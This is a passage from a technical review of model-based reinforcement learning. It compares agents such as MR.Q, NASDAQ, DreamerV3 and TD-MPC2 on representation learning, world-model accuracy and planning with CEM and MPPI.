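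When the learner updates both states equally often, w shrinks to zero as it should. But if more than about 68% of the updates are at the first state, w grows without limit. This could happen if the learner takes its starting states from an unrepresentative buffer and its next states from the model.

Ordinary replay avoids the problem. If the first state makes up 80% of the buffer, the recorded steps also lead to it about 80% of the time. This lowers both targets to 1.188w, and w shrinks again. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes is stable for linear value estimates. The mismatch might partly explain why a perfect model did not help MBPO more, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the critic's estimates were much less extreme with the perfect model than with the learned one.

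Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their argument at scale by comparing SimPLe with Rainbow, a Q-learner with a replay buffer, on the 26 games of Atari 100k. Kaiser and colleagues had reported that SimPLe needed far fewer samples than Rainbow, but Rainbow's original settings were designed for 50 million actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed Rainbow to learn after every action instead of every fourth, start learning after 1,600 actions instead of 20,000, and use 20 real rewards in each target instead of three.

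With these changes, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. It also trained on fewer steps in total, 3.2 million replayed steps compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. These results show that a Q-learner with replay, when tuned for a small amount of data, could use samples at least as efficiently as SimPLe. They do not isolate the effect of the learned model, because SimPLe trains its policy with PPO and Rainbow uses Q-learning.

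The researchers expected models to help in other ways. An agent can use a model to plan ahead when choosing actions, and even a mistaken plan produces real experience that can correct the model. In a small maze of four rooms, the agent finished episodes in fewer steps when it searched deeper before each move. An agent can also run a model backwards from a stored state to predict the state and action that came before it. This should do less harm than forward planning when the model is wrong, because a bad backward prediction mostly changes the value of a state that doesn't exist instead of corrupting the value of a real one. Backward planning learned faster than forward planning in the same maze, though replay did slightly better than backward planning in the end.

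### MR.Q: learning to predict without imagining

Training a model can also help an agent that never uses it to simulate experience or plan. To predict what happens next, a network has to pick out the features of a state that matter. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suspected that these features were the main benefit of model-based learning. Their agent, MR.Q, therefore learns to make predictions but doesn't use them to simulate experience or plan.

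MR.Q first encodes the state as a list of 512 numbers. A second network combines this list with an action to produce another 512 numbers, from which a single linear layer makes three predictions: the reward, the encoded next state, and whether the episode will end. MR.Q feeds the predicted next state back in and repeats this for five steps along a stored sequence of real actions. The total loss is

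Σ (0.1 × reward loss + next-state loss + 0.1 × ending loss)

summed over the five steps. The next-state loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual encodings. For the reward, MR.Q chooses among 65 unevenly spaced values and learns a probability for each, which copes better with rare rewards and with rewards of very different sizes.

MR.Q takes its targets from an older copy of the encoder, refreshed every 250 steps, to discourage the encoder from giving every state the same encoding. Without the copy, MR.Q's average score when it learned from joint readings fell by about 350 points out of 1,000.

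A critic and a policy then learn from the encoded states, using only real steps from the replay buffer. Their updates are much like those of other off-policy actor-critic methods. The linear equivalence between model-based and model-free learning inspired this design. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when values are linear in the features, accurate predictions of rewards and features guarantee accurate values. The theory is only a guide in practice, since forcing MR.Q's critic to be linear lowered its score by 580 points.

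Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with one set of hyperparameters in 118 environments: five Gym tasks, 28 DMC tasks with joint readings, the same 28 with camera images, and 57 Atari games. On the DMC tasks with joint readings, MR.Q averaged 835 after 500,000 actions, compared with 783 for TD-MPC2, which plans with its model, and 530 for DreamerV3, which trains its policy on trajectories generated by its model. With camera images, MR.Q averaged 602, and the next best was the model-free DrQ-v2 at 510. In Gym, MR.Q finished slightly behind TD7, another model-free agent that learns its features by prediction.

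MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 when the input is joint readings comes entirely from four tasks with a simulated dog, where MR.Q averaged 832 and TD-MPC2 averaged 416. On the other 24 tasks, TD-MPC2 was slightly ahead, averaging 844 to MR.Q's 836. So planning neither helped nor hurt much on most of these tasks.

DreamerV3's low average also depends on the choice of tasks. It scored 5 or less on all three humanoid tasks and 22 or less on all four dog tasks. Without the humanoid, dog, four-legged and fish tasks, its average over the other 18 is 758, close to the 754 that Hafner and colleagues reported on 18 tasks. These scores weaken Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's claim, in the first MBPO paper, that DreamerV3 is a Dyna-style method that succeeds in DMC. On the seven tasks where MBPO failed, DreamerV3 averaged 170 in these runs and MR.Q averaged 692.

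On Atari the order was reversed. After 2.5 million actions per game, DreamerV3 had a mean human-normalised score of 374% and a median of 125%, while MR.Q had 254% and 96%. DreamerV3's network was 40 times larger, and Hafner and colleagues had found that larger networks made DreamerV3 more sample-efficient. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from imagined training.

### What the prediction tasks contribute

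The agent in *NASDAQ* also learns features by prediction, but it predicts the next observation instead of an encoding of it. On images, it also predicts the sum of the next three rewards. For joint readings, *NASDAQ* rescales each input so that inputs with large ranges do not dominate the loss. The table gives mean scores from the June 2026 paper.

| Agent | What it uses predictions for | DMC, joint readings | DMC, images | Atari 100k |
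|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | Learning features | 805 | 606 | 93% |
| NASDAQ without prediction tasks | Nothing | 744 | 422 | 38% |
| MR.Q | Learning features | 791 | 598 | 91% |
| TD-MPC2 | Features and planning | 783 | 492 | – |
| DreamerV3 | Features and imagined training | 530 | 463 | 125% |

NASDAQ's narrow lead on joint readings does not establish that it is better than MR.Q. MR.Q scored 791 when the *NASDAQ* researchers ran it themselves, at a size matched to their own agent, but 835 in its original paper. They also changed one component of their agent for two of the 28 tasks after finding that this raised its scores. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 leads both agents, again with about 40 times as many parameters. (BBF, the model-free agent with heavy replay described earlier, has a higher mean than any of them.)

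The ablation is more informative. Removing the prediction tasks lowered NASDAQ's score by 8% on joint readings, 30% on DMC images and 59% on Atari 100k. This makes sense because joint readings already list the positions and speeds that matter, while an agent that sees images has to discover them. On joint readings, rescaling the inputs mattered more than prediction. The agent scored 593 without either, rescaling raised this to 744, and prediction added another 61 points.

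MR.Q's ablation shows the opposite pattern. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed its prediction losses and trained the encoder only to estimate values, the score fell by about 190 points when the agent's input was joint readings, but by only 70 when it was images.

The two results may be compatible. Unlike NASDAQ, MR.Q does not rescale its inputs. Without prediction it scored about 645, not far from the 593 that NASDAQ scored without rescaling or prediction. Prediction may help MR.Q partly by compensating for badly scaled inputs, though nobody has tested this directly.

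On images, the gain from prediction probably depends on how well the agent performs without it. NASDAQ's stripped-down version scored 422, well below the 510 of DrQ-v2, which has no prediction tasks. The 184 points that NASDAQ lost are therefore probably more than prediction adds to a well-designed agent. MR.Q and the full version of NASDAQ both beat DrQ-v2 by a little over 90 points.

*NASDAQ* also reports an Atari 100k comparison for SPR, an earlier model-free agent that predicts its own latent states. Removing only the prediction lowered SPR's mean score from 65% to 54% and its median from 42% to 29%. This loss is much smaller than NASDAQ's own, but it supports the same conclusion, that learning to predict saves samples when the input is an image.

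How far ahead the agent must predict varies by benchmark. Shortening MR.Q's predictions from five steps to one lowered its score by 10 points on tasks with joint readings as input, by 40 points on tasks with images, and by a mean of 33 percentage points on Atari. The same change slightly improved its Gym scores.

### How much search matters

Researchers can test agents that plan by reducing the planning. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) did this with MuZero, which uses search during training to choose actions and to produce targets for the policy network. A trained agent can also keep searching during evaluation.

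In most of the environments, search was most useful during training, where it supplied better targets and more informative experience. Shallow, simple searches often did as well as deep, complicated ones. When a trained agent faced unfamiliar situations, extra search at test time helped only slightly, and only if the model was highly accurate.

These results suggest that MuZero's policy network learns much of the improvement that search provides. They also fit the design of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which use short rollouts and a critic to estimate returns beyond them.

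### Is the saving in the representation?

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that plan. MR.Q's scores are good evidence that planning and training on imagined experience are unnecessary on many standard tasks with simulated bodies. The image ablations also indicate that an agent that never plans can benefit from learning to predict.

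But representation cannot explain MBPO's savings in Gym. MBPO's policy and critic take the raw state as input, as SAC's do, and share no features with the model, which is a separate set of networks. Any benefit must therefore come from the imagined steps. The repaired MBPO's lead over SAC on humanoid and four-legged tasks is further evidence of this. A learned model can thus save samples in at least two ways, through representation and through imagined steps, and an agent that benefits from one may gain little from the other.

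Another objection is that the benchmarks rarely require long planning. In a running task, the reward arrives at every step and depends mostly on the current movement, so a good critic can judge an action without working through its distant consequences. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* concludes that many popular environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning. Fujimoto and colleagues accept much of this objection, saying that researchers may need more complex settings to see a reliable benefit from planning, and they cite Go.

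Some of Fujimoto and colleagues' own Atari results may reflect such a benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points, DreamerV3 scored 1,310 and MR.Q scored 50. In Private Eye, where rewards are also rare, the scores were 3,046 and 100. However, DreamerV3 does not plan ahead when it acts, and its advantage could come from better exploration, its memory or its larger network. The researchers say MR.Q is not equipped for tasks that are hard to explore or require memory.

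MR.Q could provide a cleaner test. It already learns to predict latent states and rewards, so researchers could add a search that uses those predictions and leave the features, critic and training data unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this extension but decided against it because of the extra computation and tuning. Testing the extended agent on both the DMC tasks and a game that rewards long planning would show whether search helps once the agent has good features.

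## Experiments on learning models of images and other large observations

MR.Q and NASDAQ learn useful features by predicting what comes next. But a prediction can be accurate on average and still miss the few details that determine the reward. This happens easily with images, because the usual loss gives every pixel the same weight.

### A small ball on a large background

In a 64 by 64 greyscale image of a white ball on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1, the ball might cover 4 of the 4,096 pixels. The agent earns a reward only by hitting the ball with a paddle. If one model predicts the background perfectly but leaves out the ball, its squared errors add up to 4. If a second model shows the ball in the right place but makes the background 0.05 too bright, its squared errors add up to about 10. The second model has the higher loss, even though it is far more useful to the agent.

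Uncertainty about the ball's position makes the problem worse. Suppose the ball is equally likely to appear in any of ten separate positions. Guessing one position has an expected loss of 7.2, since a wrong guess has a loss of 8 (four missing white pixels and four extra ones). Leaving the ball out has a loss of only 4. The lowest expected loss, 3.6, comes from showing a ball of 10% brightness in all ten positions, but this prediction does little to help an agent that has to hit the ball.

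A static background is easy to learn, so with enough training the model can go on to learn the ball, but if the background moves, errors in predicting it may continue to outweigh errors in predicting the ball.

### Sensors with large ranges

Joint readings have far fewer dimensions than images, but a few of them can dominate the loss in the same way. *NASDAQ* examines this in OFENet, an earlier agent that learns features by predicting its next readings. At the end of training, OFENet's prediction loss was 0.015 on Ant, 139 on Humanoid and 272 on dog-run. On Humanoid and dog-run, a few readings with wide ranges produced most of the loss. OFENet scored higher than MR.Q on Ant but lower on Humanoid, and on dog-run it scored 66 to MR.Q's 300.

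The raw losses show which readings had the most influence on training, but not how accurate the predictions were, since an error of 10 is small for a quantity that varies by hundreds. *NASDAQ* corrects for this uneven influence by subtracting each reading's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, leaving out episodes with unusually low returns.

This rescaling raised OFENet's average in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) only from 567 to 587, and its Gym score by about 11%. It had a much larger effect on NASDAQ's agent without its prediction tasks, as described earlier. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the policy and critic better-scaled inputs rather than from balancing the prediction loss.

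### When better predictions do not improve control

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A learner trains its model to make the observed next states probable, then uses the model to earn reward, but predicting those states well does not ensure high reward.

One study trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of Half-Cheetah, then used each one for model-predictive control. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to produce higher reward, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship to reward. A model can become more accurate in states that a good controller never visits, which does not increase the reward.

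In another test, the researchers took a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176 when used for control. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds only about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood of the test data rose slightly. Because the change was found by a deliberate search, the test does not show how often ordinary training produces one like it, but it proves that the usual accuracy score can fail to reveal such a change.

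The proposed remedy was to give more weight to states near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Training only on states very close to that trajectory also made the controller worse, because it had no reliable predictions when it drifted away.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch with images. They replaced DreamerV3's image encoder with vision networks already trained on millions of pictures, and tested the agents on a robot arm and a simulated car. The original encoder, trained from scratch, reached the lowest image loss, although the losses are not strictly comparable because it worked with smaller images. But when they changed the table's texture or added fog and darkness, agents with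 pre-trained encoders did much better. The pre-trained encoders did not make the agents learn any faster.

A more accurate model often improves performance, but *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the relationship as highly nuanced and cites evidence that extra accuracy brings diminishing returns.

### Strong agents with weak models in Pong

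Pong is similar to the example of the ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests whether agents that play the game well have learned good models of it. The researchers trained five agents on 100,000 actions each: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, and two others that learn from predicted experience, Simulus and STORM. They then froze each agent's world model and tested it separately.

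First, a policy that had been trained in the real game played inside each frozen model for up to 512 steps. All five models made visible mistakes. In DreamerV3's model the ball disappeared, in DIAMOND's the player's paddle disappeared, and in Simulus's the ball reversed direction for no reason. STORM's model responded wrongly to the player's actions.

Next, the researchers used the agent's own learning method to train a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, and tested that policy in the real game. The second and third columns of the table show the results. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

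| Agent | Original policy | New policy in frozen model | Policy in retrained model, usual loss | Policy in retrained model, extra ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Across the 26 Atari 100k games, the new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. DIAMOND was not tested because it would have taken too long. The losses varied widely. TWISTER's score fell from 97.8 to −0.7 in Boxing but only from 1,223 to 1,164 in Bank Heist. Each agent was trained only once per game, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

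The original agents could play so well with such models because they kept collecting real samples while they learned, and these could correct the model whenever the policy began to exploit an error. The new policies had no such correction. The Pong study suggests that a model in this kind of training may serve mainly as a source of extra data near the current policy, and does not have to be a reliable simulator.

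The researchers tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. Continual correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

The last two columns of the table show results from a test of whether the ball's small size is also to blame. The researchers retrained each model on a fixed set of 100,000 steps, with and without an extra loss equal to the average squared error over the ball's pixels. In the 64 by 64 example, leaving out the ball adds only about 0.001 to the average error over the whole image, but it adds 1 to the extra loss. Even with a weight of 0.01, the extra loss penalizes the missing ball about ten times as much as the original loss does.

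Policies trained inside the models with the ball loss scored 5.8 to 12 points higher for four of the five agents. STORM did not improve, which makes sense if its main fault was in responding to actions. The researchers chose the weight that gave the best Pong scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overestimated. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the usual loss gives the ball too little weight. The models also have other faults, since no policy trained in a frozen model reached a positive average score.

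### Moving backgrounds

Distractors are parts of an observation that change but do not affect the reward. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) tests a simple form of them by appending between 16 and 256 random numbers to the joint readings of simulated robots, which leaves the best possible return unchanged. One version of the agent learned features by predicting its next observation, another by predicting the latent state its encoder would produce from that observation, and a third without predicting either.

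As the number of distractors grew, the agent that predicted observations got worse much faster than the one that predicted latent states. This fits the idea that trying to predict noise wastes capacity. But the agent without prediction did even worse, so an agent with a poor prediction target may still learn better features than one that learns from value estimates alone.

A latent-state predictor can lower its loss by discarding random noise, because no encoder can predict it. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) points out that many real distractions, such as a dancer's own shadow, are complicated but predictable. Some distractions in its test environments depend on the agent's actions, so a method can't remove them just by discarding what it can't predict or control. The proposed agent instead learns which details matter for its policy.

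Accurate prediction of a distractor can indicate a problem in the model. *Segment to Focus* (2026) studies a method that infers a hidden action from the change between video frames. The method's world model reproduced a distracting background video and random camera shake almost pixel for pixel, but to do so it had to store information about the background in what was supposed to be the agent's action. Limiting the loss to the agent's body kept the body sharp in the model's predictions and blurred the background.

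### Choosing which parts of the image to predict

The extra ball loss and the body mask both require someone to decide in advance what matters. Researchers have tried several ways to automate the choice.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct only the regions that a learned attention map selects. The model performed about as well as DreamerV3 on ordinary DMC tasks and consistently better on versions with visual distractions. *StarWM* (2026) also uses learned attention, and selects regions by whether the agent can control or predict them, without using rewards. This could be a disadvantage when something controllable is irrelevant to the task, like the dancer's shadow.

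Peng and colleagues' event-aware models use changes in brightness, instead of attention, to pick out the important parts of an image. Their program tracks the usual range of brightness at each pixel and records an event when the brightness falls outside it. The world model learns to predict these events as well as the image, and its image loss gives less weight to pixels without events. If too much of the screen changes at once, as in a cut to a new scene, the program ignores the events for that step.

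Event prediction suits games with a small ball on a static background, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Adding it raised DreamerV3's Breakout score from 27 to 72 and Simulus's from 153 to 237. DreamerV3 did worse in some other games, including Bank Heist, where its score fell from 1,019 to 743. Over six games, removing the event predictor lowered the mean human-normalised score by about 40 percentage points for both agents.

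Peng and colleagues also trained agents on plain backgrounds, then tested them with random colours or videos behind the robot. The event-aware version of DreamerV3 scored 45% higher than the original. This shows that its features worked well with new backgrounds, but not that it could have learned with moving distractors in the training images, which would have produced events of their own.

Another option is a more detailed image model such as DIAMOND, which builds each frame by removing noise over several steps. It can therefore show the ball in one position instead of showing a faint ball in all ten possible positions. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, DIAMOND scored 133 in Breakout, about five times DreamerV3's score. However, sharp frames can still be wrong, as when DIAMOND's frozen Pong model failed to track the paddle.

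### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

If an agent does not need the image itself, its model can predict only an encoding of the next image. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tests this by removing DreamerV3's image-reconstruction loss and training the model to predict the encoding from its memory. The new loss measures the angle between the predicted and actual encodings.

Dreamer-CDP was tested for a million steps in Crafter, a lightweight version of Minecraft. The Crafter score gives extra credit for rare achievements, so unlocking a new one in 1% of episodes counts for more than raising a familiar one from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2%, compared with a published score of 14.5% for DreamerV3, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Dreamer-CDP's total reward was lower, at 9.8 compared with 11.7 for DreamerV3.

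With neither image reconstruction nor the new prediction loss, the score fell to 3.2%. Two earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction had reached only 7.3% and 4.7%. So an agent doesn't need to predict pixels in Crafter, but its score depends heavily on what replaces pixel prediction.

JEDI allows a more direct comparison because Lim and colleagues built it from DIAMOND and changed mainly the space in which it makes predictions. In tests on five games, also training JEDI's encoder to reconstruct the image slightly lowered its score, and using an encoder trained separately to reconstruct images lowered it most. JEDI and DIAMOND had similar mean scores on Atari 100k, but their scores on individual games differed widely. JEDI's biggest relative gains came in games where DIAMOND scored close to random play, while DIAMOND tended to do better in games where scores were already high.

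### Predicting only values

A model can also leave out everything that does not affect the agent's value estimates. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea an exact form. For a policy π and any function v of the state, the Bellman update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where the average runs over the policy's actions and the next states. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same answers from both.

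Suppose the ball has 10 possible positions, the background has 100 possible patterns, and the agent has three actions. There are 1,000 states, so a full transition table has 3 million entries. If the background affects neither the ball nor the reward, the values depend only on the ball's position. The model then needs correct probabilities only for the ball's next position after each state and action, which is 30,000 numbers, and its background predictions can be completely wrong.

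Maximum-likelihood training does not take advantage of this. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the class of models is too small to contain the true one, the most likely model may give wrong values even if another model in the class gives the correct ones. For example, the most likely model might use its limited capacity to predict the background.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on small tasks, including Catch, in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. The models trained on values led to better policies, especially when the models had the least capacity. MuZero applies roughly the same principle on a much larger scale.

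The functions are difficult to choose because the relevant ones are the value functions the agent is still trying to learn. In the small tasks, Grimm and colleagues used the values of random policies or functions that the agent's network could represent. MuZero uses its own changing estimates, which can be poor early in training.

### Why pixels help when rewards are rare

These estimates are least useful when the agent has not yet found a reward. If it has never hit the ball, its value estimates can settle at zero, as in the combination lock. An encoder that gives every image the same code then allows perfect predictions of the reward and the next code, so these losses do not require the code to represent the ball. A pixel loss does, if only weakly, because its target is the actual image, which the encoder cannot change.

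*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) warns that this collapse can happen when an agent goes a long time without a reward. It also found that reconstructing only the relevant parts of the image was enough to prevent the collapse, but that reconstructing the whole image could stop an agent from learning at all when there were distractors.

*Bridging State and History Representations* compares predicting observations with predicting latent states on 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards. According to *NASDAQ*'s summary, predicting observations worked better on these tasks, while predicting latent states worked better with noise and distractors.

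A common safeguard against collapse, which MR.Q also uses, is to treat the next state's code as a fixed target. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, agents without this safeguard lost much of the variety in their 50-number codes and earned lower returns. The paper proves that, for a simple linear encoder, the safeguard prevents initially distinct features from merging, but this does not guarantee that the ball is among those features. Dreamer-CDP uses the same safeguard, and its Crafter score shows that latent prediction can work when rewards are fairly rare.

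### Reusing a model for a new task

A model that keeps only what matters for one reward may be useless when the reward changes. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. In the first task, the agent earns a reward for reaching the right-hand column, so it can always move right without knowing its position. In the second, the reward is in the middle column. An agent that has reduced all nine squares to a single state cannot tell when to stop, while one that still records its column can learn the new task.

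In the ball example, a value-equivalent model would fail if the designer began rewarding the agent for matching a background pattern, while a model of the full image could still be useful. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that a mismatch between the model's objective and the policy's is often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes.

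A designer can prepare for more tasks by adding functions for the model to preserve, but each independent function adds 3,000 equations in the example. To handle every possible reward, the model would have to preserve 1,000 independent functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model satisfies all the resulting equations, so the learned model would also have to predict the background.

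## Experiments on planning with many action dimensions

An agent that plans has to search its model for a good plan, and the search gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows. The planner may miss a good plan that the model would have scored highly, which is a search failure, or find one that scores highly only because the model is wrong, which is the model exploitation described earlier. More searching reduces search failures but can make exploitation worse, so the remedy depends on the cause. The original search failed if another search finds a higher-scoring plan in the same model, while a real return far below the predicted return means the prediction was wrong.

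### The cross-entropy method and MPPI

Many planners for continuous actions use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly draws random plans and concentrates on the best ones. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it with a small model that predicts encodings of camera images. In one of their tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A plan scores well if the encoding predicted for its final state is close to the encoding of a goal image. The planner works as follows:

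1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, which has a mean and a spread for every number in the plan. At the start, each mean is 0 and each spread is 1.
2. Run every sequence through the model and score the result.
3. Keep the best 30 sequences.
4. Replace the means and spreads with those of the best 30, and draw again.

On Push-T the planner repeats this for up to 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined rollouts per plan, and then carries out the mean sequence. On the other tasks it stops after 10 rounds, or 3,000 rollouts.

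Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which TD-MPC2 uses, is similar, but instead of weighting the best sequences equally, it weights each in proportion to exp(R/λ), where R is the predicted return and λ is a temperature. If three sequences have returns of 10, 9 and 5 and λ is 1, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With λ = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the first. The new mean is the weighted average of the sequences. MPPI usually replans after every action, starting from the rest of the old plan.

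### Searching for 80 numbers

Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has eight action dimensions, so a ten-step plan consists of 80 numbers. Suppose a good plan needs every number to be in the correct half of its range. A plan drawn uniformly at random meets this condition with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. With 9,000 draws, the probability of finding at least one such plan is still only about 7 × 10⁻²¹.

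CEM does far better when each number contributes separately to the score, because no single draw has to get all 80 right. Suppose the score is the sum of the 80 numbers, so the right half is the positive one. The best tenth of the plans score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. This gain is spread over 80 numbers, so each mean rises by about 1.75/√80 = 0.2 per round. Averaging only 30 plans also adds a random error of about 1/√30 = 0.18 to each mean, but these errors partly cancel across rounds. After ten rounds, the means have risen by about 2, with random errors of about 0.6, and all 80 means are positive more than nine times in ten.

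The advantage shrinks as plans get longer or bodies have more joints. A ten-step plan for a humanoid with 61 action dimensions contains 610 numbers. The improvement per round falls to 0.07 while the random error stays at 0.18, and after ten rounds about one number in nine is still on the wrong side. A larger sample would help but would require more computation.

Refinement can also produce a poor plan. If half of the best plans steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average goes straight into it. The sampled plans can also converge on a mediocre plan before the search finds a better one. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that CEM may not find the best plan and becomes harder to use as the action space grows.

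If only a perfect plan scores above zero, the search has no partly successful plans to refine. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and value function, a search over 1,000 random plans finds a successful one 63% of the time if the plans are three steps long, but only about once in ten million searches if they are ten steps long. Yet the agent could solve the task by trying each action once in the model at each step and comparing the values of the next states. This is one reason that planners such as TD-MPC2 look only three steps ahead and use a critic to estimate the return after that.

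### Planning over raw actions

Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, tried the 80-number search on Ant. Their agent inferred a reward from demonstrations, learned a model, and chose its actions with plain MPPI, using 512 sequences and five rounds. The robot learned to walk, but it was hard to get MPPI to perform as well as a trained policy. On a driving task with two action dimensions, the same method needed fewer than half as many interactions as the policy-based method. However, the driving agent started with an approximate model, while the Ant agent had to learn both its model and its reward, so search failure may not be the only reason for the weaker results on Ant.

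Planning over raw actions failed more severely in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026). Hegde and colleagues trained several kinds of world model on about 200 human demonstrations per task, for Push-T and five simulated robot-arm tasks. CEM, MPPI and a third sampling planner succeeded in only 3% to 8% of attempts, averaged over the tasks. They conclude that the planners exploited errors in the models.

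That is plausible, because Maes and colleagues had used the same kind of planning successfully on Push-T with a model trained on 20,000 episodes. But the planners of Hegde and colleagues also searched much less, trying 64 sequences in each of three rounds, or 192 rollouts per plan. A plan for most of the robot-arm tasks had 175 numbers. If the score were a simple sum, keeping the best eight sequences would improve each number by about 0.12 per round, with a random error of 0.35. So the planners may have missed good plans as well as chosen bad ones, and we can't tell these two failures apart from success rates alone.

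### Searching among a policy's actions

Hegde and colleagues had much better results when they searched over the inputs of a trained policy. Their policy is a flow-matching network, which turns a list of random numbers into a short sequence of actions resembling the human demonstrations. The planner varies the random numbers, uses the policy to turn them into actions, and scores the actions in the model. This helps because nearly every candidate is now a sensible action sequence. It does not reduce the number of dimensions, since the list of random numbers is as long as the list of actions.

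When CEM searched this noise space, the success rate rose from 94.0% for the policy alone to 97.6% on a lifting task, and from 80.4% to 87.2% on fitting a nut onto a peg. It fell from 82.8% to 78.8% on moving a can. Each figure comes from 250 attempts. Most of the success comes from the policy, and planning adds a little on average.

Hegde and colleagues also rescale each of the planner's noise lists to the usual Euclidean norm. A list of 35 standard normal numbers typically has a norm of about √35 ≈ 5.9, but averaging the best lists produces ones with smaller norms, which were rare in the policy's training. Without rescaling, success on the can task dropped to 23%.

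A planner can also start its search from a policy's proposal without being limited to actions the policy would produce. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) uses the proposal as CEM's initial mean. The policy is a large pretrained robot network fine-tuned on a few demonstrations. A video model also generates a video of the task being completed, and the planner aims for a series of frames from that video instead of the final goal.

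The method was tested on four pick-and-place tasks with a real robot arm, using 40 demonstrations in all, and on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated two-stage tasks. The table shows each method's success rate over 80 attempts on the robot and 50 in simulation.

| Method | Real robot arm | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning towards the final goal | 0% | 0% |
| Policy without planning | 13.8% | 38% |
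| Planning towards subgoals, generic start | 55.0% | 22% |
| Planning towards subgoals, policy start | 68.8% | 60% |

On the real robot, planning towards the final goal probably failed because reaching for an object can make the scene look less like the goal at first, and the benefit comes only after the two steps that the planner considers. Subgoals fix this by changing the planner's target. The number of dimensions was not the cause, since each plan had only eight numbers (four action dimensions over two steps). Starting from the policy added 11 successes in 80 attempts, eight of them on one task.

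The starting point mattered more on LIBERO-10, which has seven action dimensions. Planning from a generic start did worse than running the policy directly, while planning from the policy's proposal did much better. This fits the argument that a good start becomes more valuable as the search grows, though the tasks differ in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also provide direct evidence of search failure. On identical Push-T planning problems, scored by the same model, the search that started from the policy matched ten rounds of the generic search in four. Its final plans had 24% lower predicted cost, so the generic search had missed better plans in the model. Real success rates also rose, which suggests that the lower predicted cost did not come merely from errors in the model. Even starting from a policy that alone succeeded in only 3.3% of medium-length tasks raised the planner's estimated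 maximum success rate from 34% to 48%.

### When the planner collects the data

A learned policy can also cause trouble if its actions differ from the planner's. In agents like TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the real actions, but the critic learns the value of a separate policy network, using the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state. Suppose that action is really worth 5, but the critic estimates 8. A model-free agent would eventually try it and correct the estimate. If the planner always chooses something else, the agent may never test it, and the 8 keeps inflating the values of earlier states. The planner then favours plans that end in those states.

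Using the planner's action in every target would require a separate search for each of the 256 samples in a training batch.

Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, which lowered MR.Q's score on every Gym and DMC task they examined except Ant. On humanoid-stand, which is scored out of 1,000, adding the planner lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points, while removing it from TD-MPC2 lowered TD-MPC2's score by 234. Yet MR.Q predicted the value of a plan more accurately on this task, with an average error of 4 compared with 41 for TD-MPC2. Model accuracy therefore can't explain why planning helped TD-MPC2 but harmed MR.Q.

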